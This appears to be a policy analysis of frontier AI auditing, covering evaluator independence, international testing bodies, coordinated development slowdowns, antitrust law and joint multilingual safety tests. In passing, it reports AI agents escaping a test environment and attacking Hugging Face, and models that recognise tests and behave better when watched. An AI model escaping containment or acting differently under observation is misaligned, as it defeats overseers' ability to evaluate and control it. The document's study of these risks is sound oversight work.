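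Audits could also help careful developers compete. A careless company can make the same claims about safety as a careful one without paying for the work behind them. If audits let customers tell the two apart, careful developers might win more business. Brundage and colleagues note that leaders of the American aviation industry supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without them.

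This is an argument about how markets would respond to credible audits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, didn't exist when they wrote the paper. At the end of 2025, outside assessment was voluntary and involved only a few developers. Brundage and colleagues doubt that markets will be enough, because some frontier developers sell little or nothing to businesses and others may profit in the short term from cutting corners, so they want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, and so might gain from wider auditing.

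Developers' actions so far are weaker evidence of a commercial benefit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all describe government testing as a source of trust or confidence, but their accounts don't mention any customer, insurer or investor whose decision depended on a test. In CIO Dive, Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, described the May 2026 agreements as "political insurance" for companies that buy AI. On this view, buyers want a supplier that is on good terms with the government, whatever the tests find.

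That insurance has limits. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a security risk, although the company was a CAISI partner.

### Who chooses the evaluator?

A good result is informative only if careless developers are much less likely to get one. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that a test passes 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones. (The numbers are invented.) A customer who sees a pass can be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% confident that the developer is careful.

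Now suppose that developers can try up to three evaluators, whose errors are independent, and publish only passing results. Almost every careful developer will pass at least once, but so will 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the careless ones. The customer's confidence falls to about 60%, even though all three evaluators are honest. If developers could also put pressure on the evaluators, customers would have even less reason to trust a pass.

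Evaluators already describe such pressure. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days but got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

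An evaluator's financial ties to a developer can also create a conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic as evaluators, with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

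An evaluator can depend on a developer even if it charges no fee. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It otherwise takes no payment from them or their employees. Some of its staff have close friends or relationships inside AI companies, and it shares a building with some of the companies' staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen evaluation organisations, because people with the right skills have often worked for developers.

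The voluntary accord that six American technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 lets the companies choose their auditor. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim to have a committee of their own boards review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor may still find problems, but the company could then decide not to hire it again.

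A public institute doesn't rely on developers for income, which makes its findings easier to believe. But it can come under pressure from its own government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the government could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

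CAISI needs the money, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. The government dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began to ask why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

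A government test does less for a developer's reputation when its rules and results are secret, because customers learn only that the developer agreed to take part. The White House, for example, finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

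#### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is disclosure. Under the AEF-1 standard, evaluators should report the conditions of a test and any conflicts of interest. The public learned through this kind of disclosure that SecureBio had four days for its test. Readers then knew to be cautious about the result, but disclosure didn't give SecureBio more time.

Brundage and colleagues propose stronger protections. Auditors' pay should never depend on their findings, lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine, and people who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on related audits. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient auditor. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the developer. Auditors should choose their own measures of success.

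Financial auditors often limit how much of their income comes from any one client, typically to 10 or 15%. That would be difficult in an industry with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research on ways to pay auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the developer to pay. They also propose an independent body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their credentials, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

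Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. This would do the most to shift power from developers to evaluators, because as long as a developer can refuse access, an evaluator has to keep it willing to cooperate, no matter who pays for the evaluation.

Even an independent test would not be conclusive. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam says models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results are weak evidence of how a model behaves outside the specific settings of the test. For a seal to be credible, the evaluator would therefore have to state what it tested, when and under what conditions.

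### One test for several countries

A developer that sells worldwide would like a test in one country to count in the others. OpenAI comes close to making this argument in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, which explains why the company helped to found the Appia Foundation. Appia will turn international standards into detailed criteria that outside assessors can use. OpenAI expects this to produce "more reusable evidence", and wants a network of national institutes to share methods and recognise trusted evidence.

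OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a single national safety regime in the United States, with the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced systems through CAISI.

The estimates from *Frontier AI Auditing* give a rough idea of what mutual recognition could save. If each of the Network's ten members required its own AAL-2 audit, at $1 million each, a developer would pay $10 million. If all ten accepted a single audit, it would pay $1 million. Governments would probably want to run some tests themselves, especially those involving classified information. If a fifth of each audit remained national, the developer would pay $0.8 million for the common part and $2 million for the ten national parts, or $2.8 million in total.

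A developer that uses one outside body instead of several may benefit more from the time it saves than from lower fees. Anthropic stayed in daily contact with its government testers during critical periods, and ten such projects at once would compete for many of the same engineers. An audit at AAL-2 also takes months, so completing ten in sequence could delay a launch by years. Using one body would also reduce the risk of leaks, because fewer testers would need copies of unprotected models.

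The savings from avoiding duplicate tests are still hypothetical. According to NPR, no law requires outside evaluations, and the EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers use them. A developer that can limit itself to two voluntary agreements has few duplicate tests to avoid. The savings would become real if several important markets made testing compulsory, and a developer that expects this has a reason to support common testing methods now.

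Recognition would also need regular renewal. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose certificates that lapse or lose status after an important change. Participating countries would have to agree on which changes count as important. Otherwise a developer could pass a single test and still face ten separate decisions about whether the result was out of date.

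### What an international body would add

A developer that has agreements with the institutes in both Washington and London would gain little expertise and probably few new findings from an international body, since much of the body's skill would come from those same institutes. Testing in other languages and cultures is a partial exception, because local testers know things that American and British ones don't. But a developer can get some of this without an international body. Microsoft is already working with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore on multilingual safety tests through MLCommons, a non-profit.

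A developer would gain more from helping to shape international testing methods than national ones if many markets applied the international methods. But the Network's guidance is voluntary, so for now a developer gains less from influencing it than from influencing the rules of a large market such as the United States or the EU.

Mutual recognition is the clearest case for international action, because no institute can make another country accept its test results. Even this doesn't require a central laboratory, since governments could agree on common standards and accept one another's tests, as OpenAI suggests.

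An international body could also make a good result more credible abroad. A foreign government may doubt an American institute's verdict on an American company, particularly if the institute reports to the White House. A body run by several governments would be harder for any one of them to control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the organisation that would oversee auditors have several sources of funding and a board whose members several governments can appoint and remove.

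Some proposals would leave most auditing to private organisations under public supervision. Governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and giving one institution control of all testing would concentrate a great deal of power. An international body that followed this model would approve evaluators and set the terms for recognising their work, but others would run most of the tests.

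Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, and perhaps security-cleared staff from several countries. It could be used, among other things, to check whether the United States and China were keeping a safety agreement. A developer would gain little commercially from such an intrusive inspection unless governments made it a condition of something the developer wanted.

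## Why do some developers ask for an international body while others hold back?

A developer that already works with good national testers would learn little more from an international body. Yet in 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all called for common rules on frontier AI that would eventually reach beyond the United States. Their main reason was that a developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but keeps its place if they slow down too. No company can arrange a joint slowdown by itself, and no national institute can arrange one that includes companies in other countries.

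### Slowing down together

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two equal developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. Each can pace itself, taking extra time for safety work, or race. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Racing also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would bring both companies lawsuits, lost customers and harsh new laws. Each expects to lose 2 from accidents if one of them races and 4 if both do.

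| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A races | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading companies.

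Now suppose both developers join a body that detects racing half the time and can withhold benefits from an offender. Racing still brings an extra payoff of 1, so those benefits must be worth more than 2 to make pacing the better choice. If the agreement takes effect only when both have signed, neither risks slowing down alone.

Anthropic has made a conditional offer of this kind. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company's research institute said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead contrasts this with a 2023 open letter that asked every developer to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

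The hard part for an international body is detecting developers that race ahead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions, which nobody could then detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks just like one that is answering users' questions. A body that monitored developers only from outside would almost never catch one racing, so its penalties would deter nobody.

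A company that is behind may also gain less than the leader from an agreement to slow down. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 10. If both slow down, A, the leader, gets 7 and B gets 3. If they race, B has a good chance of overtaking A, so each expects 5, or 1 after losing 4 to accidents. The agreement therefore leaves A better off by 6 and B by 2. But if B thinks it would lose only 1 to accidents, it values a race at 4 and will refuse to sign. A would prefer the agreement even with no risk of accidents, because 7 is more than 5, so a leader's support for a slowdown is weak evidence that it believes the danger is great.

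A New Indian Express column describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two rivals. In one case, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. The column applies this to the United States and China, but it suggests that an evaluation body could also win over lagging companies by sharing convincing evidence about accidents.

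### What the developers have asked for

OpenAI made the most direct request. On 8 June, its chief executive and chief scientist published a plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), saying there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They argued for the organisation on the grounds that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape".

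Sam Altman took a similar message to the G7 summit in France nine days later. He told the leaders that the world needed a forum to set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of AI's abilities and risks, and help nations cooperate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). In the Financial Times on 1 July, he added the conditions that the United States would lead the forum and that the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports. Access to the technology, which OpenAI sells, would be a powerful benefit reserved for members.

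In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started with national law, proposing that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Internationally, he wanted a coalition of democracies with compatible rules, which he thought would work better than separate national rules and burden companies less. The coalition would attract members by offering them benefits and putting countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage, much as Nordhaus's climate club would.

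In July, Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the federal government would supervise it. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among leading developers if necessary. Hassabis hoped it would become a starting point for international standards. He told Axios that it could be running before the end of the year and that the heads of the other leading companies agreed with him "at a high level" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

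Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three plans to existing regulators. Amodei's resembles the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Hassabis's resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision. Altman's resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it is the only one of the three that is international from the start.

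Pressure also came from employees. In July, staff at leading companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they didn't want a pause yet but wanted one to be possible later, with help from a third party.

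Amodei's position hardened in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei called this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, which makes sense because outside observers can learn little without it. He also said that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

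### Secrets, delays and recorded warnings

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A rival could also use the developer's training methods to build its own version. Each additional tester or government with access is another possible source of a leak.

When evaluators test a model on the developer's premises, the weights don't have to leave the company. But evaluators who work inside a company see more of its methods than outsiders who can only send questions to a model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but thinks the companies haven't given the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

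Developers can also protect a model with confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep it encrypted even while it runs. Testers can then send it prompts on a machine outside the company without being able to copy the weights. The same hardware can hide the testers' prompts from the developer. This works for tests that need only the model's outputs, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to read training records or interview staff.

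Delay hurts a developer more in a fast-moving field. According to Felstead, METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 19% during a 30-day review. A developer can save time by letting testers start before training ends, so that the final review covers only what has changed. The competitive disadvantage largely disappears if rivals have to wait as well.

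A tester's written warning can also become evidence. If a developer releases the model anyway and someone is harmed, the warning shows that the company knew of the danger. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care, so a warning could still be used against a company that had complied. Regulators may want testers' records too. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) planned to demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR about a series of incidents involving AI agents.

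Even a voluntary promise can create legal risk. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the FTC might be able to punish companies that break the public commitments they made in the White House accord.

Lawmakers could reduce this legal risk without excusing negligence. For example, a statute could keep a tester's report out of court if the developer fixed the flaw within an agreed time, but allow it as evidence if the developer ignored the warning. Developers would then have less reason to avoid learning about problems.

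Developers that let others investigate lose control over what the public hears. According to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face each published an account of the Hugging Face attack. An unfavorable report does the most damage just before a product launch or a share sale. Anthropic, for example, was preparing for a stock-market listing in September.

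Agreed publication rules could give a developer time to fix a flaw, correct factual errors in the report and ask testers to remove trade secrets. The testers would then publish on a fixed date. Developers would have less to fear if they could veto publication, but readers would learn little from the reports they approved.

### Competition law

An agreement between AI developers to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, which is called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds outright, including most agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that courts could treat a coordinated pause the same way, because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

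Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic risks from AI more sympathetically, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

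How companies arrange a slowdown affects the legal risk. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer should stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until somebody had investigated and reduced the danger. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk.

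| Who decides on the pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers, by formal agreement | High |
| One auditor, under separate contracts with each developer | Lower than for a formal agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The government, by law | Very low, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy |

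An international evaluation body would most resemble the single auditor, unless its member governments gave its decisions legal force. It would also face the problem, identified by Felstead, that the firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help to prove that the companies made an illegal agreement.

These worries are older than the calls for a slowdown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside the companies that working with competitors would attract scrutiny from regulators at home and abroad, and notes that Anthropic had asked for official guidance. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, finds that existing American law on joint research offers only partial protection.

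The Justice Department and the FTC could help by announcing that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as an article in Lawfare proposes. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Amodei's September essay went further and asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Felstead thinks an act of Congress would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Even an act of Congress would protect companies only from American law, so an international body would need similar assurances from its other members.

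A body that only tests models creates much less legal risk, because a developer that submits its own model and receives a private report has not agreed with anyone to limit output. The risk comes mainly from a shared slowdown, which is also what the leading companies most want from a common body.

### Conflict with the home government

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with an American directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Broadband Breakfast, Anthropic didn't think the government's security concern justified these steps. A developer that had promised an international body access to its models would have to break either that promise or the directive if any of the testers were foreign. The same difficulty arose later in the year when the United States blocked early access for AISI.

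The host state could reduce the risk by approving foreign testing in advance and listing the cases in which it may withdraw approval. Its own institute could also run the most sensitive tests and pass the results to the other members. Altman's idea of a US-led forum would make conflict with Washington less likely, but other governments would have more reason to doubt its neutrality.

### What each kind of company stands to gain

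The two-firm example and the costs of joining suggest what different companies should want.

| Company | Likely effect of joining | Expected position |
|---|---|---|
| Market leader | A shared slowdown protects its lead, but it has the most secrets to lose | Supports common limits if they bind its rivals |
| Close follower | It no longer risks falling further behind, but finds it harder to overtake | Depends on how much it fears an accident |
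| Open-weight developer | It can't recall a model after publishing the weights, so a failed test may end the release | Accepts shared test methods, resists approval before release |
| Chinese developer | American rivals slow down, but an American-led body may examine its models | Joins only if the rules apply equally and come without chip restrictions |
| Chip supplier | Testing costs it little, but slower development may reduce demand for chips | Accepts testing, resists limits on computing power |

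Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for coordinated limits. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers these two companies well ahead of everyone else.

The prediction fits the followers less well. Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI supported versions of Amodei's plan within hours of its publication, according to Miller. Musk's support committed him to little, since Il Foglio reports it as a social media post that said "Dario is right". Hassabis had already gone further by proposing a body that could slow his own company. He may fear an accident more than the model assumes. Google also earns most of its money from other products, so a slower race would hurt it less.

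Miller's list of supporters does not include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, or Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both signed the White House accord, but AI Central points out that it has no enforcement mechanism, so their signatures are little evidence of whether they would accept limits from an outside body.

Nvidia has a particular reason to be wary of Amodei's version. In his June essay, members of the democratic coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. He praised bills in Congress that would tighten controls on exports to China. Nvidia would lose customers under these rules even if it had no objection to testing.

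The same rules make the offer unattractive to Chinese developers, who would face limits on chips as well as on the pace of their work. According to Romero, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote that Amodei's plan would "exclude China from the global AI governance system", though Chinese developers may see things differently. Hassabis's plan would apply to frontier models from any country, so a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have a commercial reason to take the tests.

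### Do the leaders want to burden smaller rivals?

Critics see a commercial motive in the leaders' enthusiasm. Il Foglio argues that Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators is a way of raising rivals' costs, because a constraint that Anthropic imposes on itself becomes an advantage once governments extend it to others. The newspaper likens Amodei to both groups in an example from the economist Bruce Yandle. American Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal alcohol when the shops were closed.

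According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has made a similar charge, describing the companies' safety campaign as a moat meant to keep competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only established companies can easily afford heavy regulation, and that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small company. An audit at $1 million, the lower estimate for AAL-2, is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 20% for a start-up that earns $5 million.

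The usual reply to concerns about the burden on small companies is that rules can exempt them. Important parts of two frontier AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Amodei cites this as evidence that Anthropic has tried to protect smaller firms. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the burden.

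Which developers the rules cover depends on what the threshold measures. A limit based on revenue would exempt a well-funded newcomer that has built a dangerous model but has few customers. Amodei's June proposal uses computing power and Hassabis's uses test scores, so both could cover that company. These measures are better at finding dangerous models, but they also cover the entrants most likely to challenge the leaders. Hassabis would exempt models from start-ups and universities that don't meet his threshold, and would put representatives of open-source developers on the body's board.

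Hassabis would also update his threshold as the technology improves, which would keep the number of regulated companies small. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear, so the threshold should not rise above the level at which models gain this ability.

Amodei asks for two policies that would cost Anthropic money, which would be odd if the company only wanted protection. He wants federal legislation to leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their own carelessness. OpenAI's preference for a single national regime fits the critics' account better, although a company could also want one set of rules because it is cheaper to follow.

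Even if the critics are right about motives, they may still be wrong about the policy. As the two-firm example shows, a leading firm would gain from a shared slowdown whether or not the danger is real. Governments therefore need their own evidence about the danger and should be cautious about letting the leading firms choose the threshold.

### Alternatives to joining

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may create a common standards body without waiting for governments. Their working groups began meeting in July to discuss it, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Altman said the leading companies must create one even if the American government doesn't support it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

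The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies want it to turn their existing safety promises into testable standards. According to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, the companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. People involved in the plan doubted that CAISI had the skills and money to test the most advanced models.

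The authority would make it easier for these companies to do without an international body. They could agree on test methods without showing their models to foreign governments or waiting for diplomats. But it could not make any country accept a test result, and companies that stayed out would not have to follow its rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the authority, like Hassabis's proposal, is modelled on FINRA. FINRA, however, answers to a government regulator. Without such supervision, three competitors that agreed to slow down would be in a weak position under competition law. The authority could therefore replace an international body's work on shared test methods more easily than it could coordinate a slowdown.

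American legislation could change developers' incentives more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, although Anthropic is helping to design an industry body.

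State laws require less of developers. Amodei's June essay describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. OpenAI supports all three in its policy agenda, and its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes building a national framework on what the state laws have in common. Disclosure has limits when a company writes its own account. Mowshowitz says Anthropic prepared one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one for its real decisions, and he doubts that a reporting rule could stop a determined company from gaming it.

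A federal requirement for outside testing would make joining an international body cheaper, because developers would have to pay for much of the testing anyway. If the law required half of the spending in the participation model's starting case, joining would add 3 to a developer's costs instead of 6, and the coverage needed to make joining worthwhile would fall from 40% to 10%.

The same law could also make an international body less necessary to American developers. If Congress limited the pace of every frontier company in the United States, each would know that its domestic rivals had slowed down too, and none would have to fear a lawsuit for agreeing to slow down. American developers would then need the international body mainly to slow foreign rivals, which Congress could bar from the American market but could not slow down elsewhere.

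## What do governments without leading AI developers gain?

The US Congress could require most of the leading developers to open their models to testers. If Kenya's parliament passed the same law, a developer that disliked it could stop selling in Kenya and lose little revenue. Most governments are in Kenya's position. On their own they usually have no influence over frontier developers, so they may accept limited influence through an international evaluation body, on terms that a host state would find too weak.

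### What limited influence can provide

Early warning helps a government prepare for a model even if it can't delay the release. Suppose a health ministry needs six weeks to fix the software flaws that a new model will help criminals exploit. If a testing body warned it four weeks before launch, its hospitals would be exposed for two weeks, rather than the six they would face if the ministry learned of the model on launch day. This works only if the warning identifies the software at risk and the ministry has people who can repair it.

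Britain has used its access to AI models to help make them safer, but its experience also shows how easily a government can lose that access. Reports from its AI Security Institute (AISI) led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards in 2025, but a year later Anthropic withheld a new model from AISI before launch. OpenAI's changes benefited people in every country, though far fewer people learned exactly what the testers had found.

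Advance knowledge is especially useful in cyber defence, because a model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. At a United Nations event, the moderator asked how countries could move towards "a fair global benefit sharing of AI in cybersecurity". An evaluation body could help without giving them access to the model. If its testers found that a model could break into a common type of server, they could tell members' cyber agencies to repair those servers first.

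Trained staff are one of the fixed benefits in the participation model. They are more dependable than benefits that require developers' cooperation, because a government keeps its staff even if that cooperation ends. Staff who speak the country's languages can also look for failures that tests in English would miss.

A say in evaluation methods matters because test designers decide what counts as harm. If they leave out a type of fraud that is common in Kenya, a model can pass and still be dangerous to Kenyans.

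### Three joint tests

The Network has used joint testing exercises to pursue the last three of these benefits: training, language tests and a say in methods. Its members had published three of these exercises by October 2026.

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes three sets of questions: school maths problems, reading questions (some with no answer in the text), and questions in fourteen languages. The members knew that leading models already did very well on the first two sets. They wanted to find out whether three institutes could run the same test and get the same result.

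All three teams gave the model eight worked examples before each maths problem, but at first it scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. When the teams compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to pick out the final number. Correcting this raised Singapore's score to 96.2%. If Singapore had required 95% for approval, it would have rejected the model because of a fault in its own marking.

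On the reading test, the Americans scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, compared with 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The Americans had spent more time improving their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. Such differences in method matter more when the test measures a dangerous ability, because an institute that tries less hard to draw out the ability will report less danger.

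The American team ran the language test, supplying worked examples only in English. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

The second exercise, in February 2025, had one strand on languages and another on cybersecurity. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The language strand tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua, Ramiah and colleagues, 2026) covers English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

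Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on more than 6,000 translated prompts. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. Sometimes a model added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

The automatic marker disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, including 15.0% of the time in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Tests that nobody has checked locally can therefore also be unreliable for a wealthy country with a widely used language, such as Japan.

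The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that testers who check only an agent's final answer may miss a risk in the steps it took to reach that answer. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng, Nikshith and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated the English material into eight other languages and had native speakers check it. This time they used two AI models as markers so they could compare the two.

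The AI models used as markers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the model. In most categories, the disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Governments that want to test agents cheaply in many languages therefore can't yet rely on AI models to do the marking.

All three exercises were mainly meant to improve methods, and at least the first two used models that any institute could download. Members gained practice and learned where their measurements went wrong, but they got no early warning about an unreleased model.

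### Who did what

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) classifies each member's role in the three exercises, based on the published reports. It distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, control over the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs.

| Part played across the three exercises | Members | Exercises in which they led or designed new parts |
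|---|---|---|
| Led all three and ran models in each | Singapore, United Kingdom | All three |
| Led one and ran models in it | United States (first), Japan (second) | One each |
| Led none, ran models in two | Australia | Two |
| Led none, ran models in one | France, South Korea, European Union | France two, South Korea one, European Union none |
| No record of running models | Kenya, Canada | Kenya one, Canada none |

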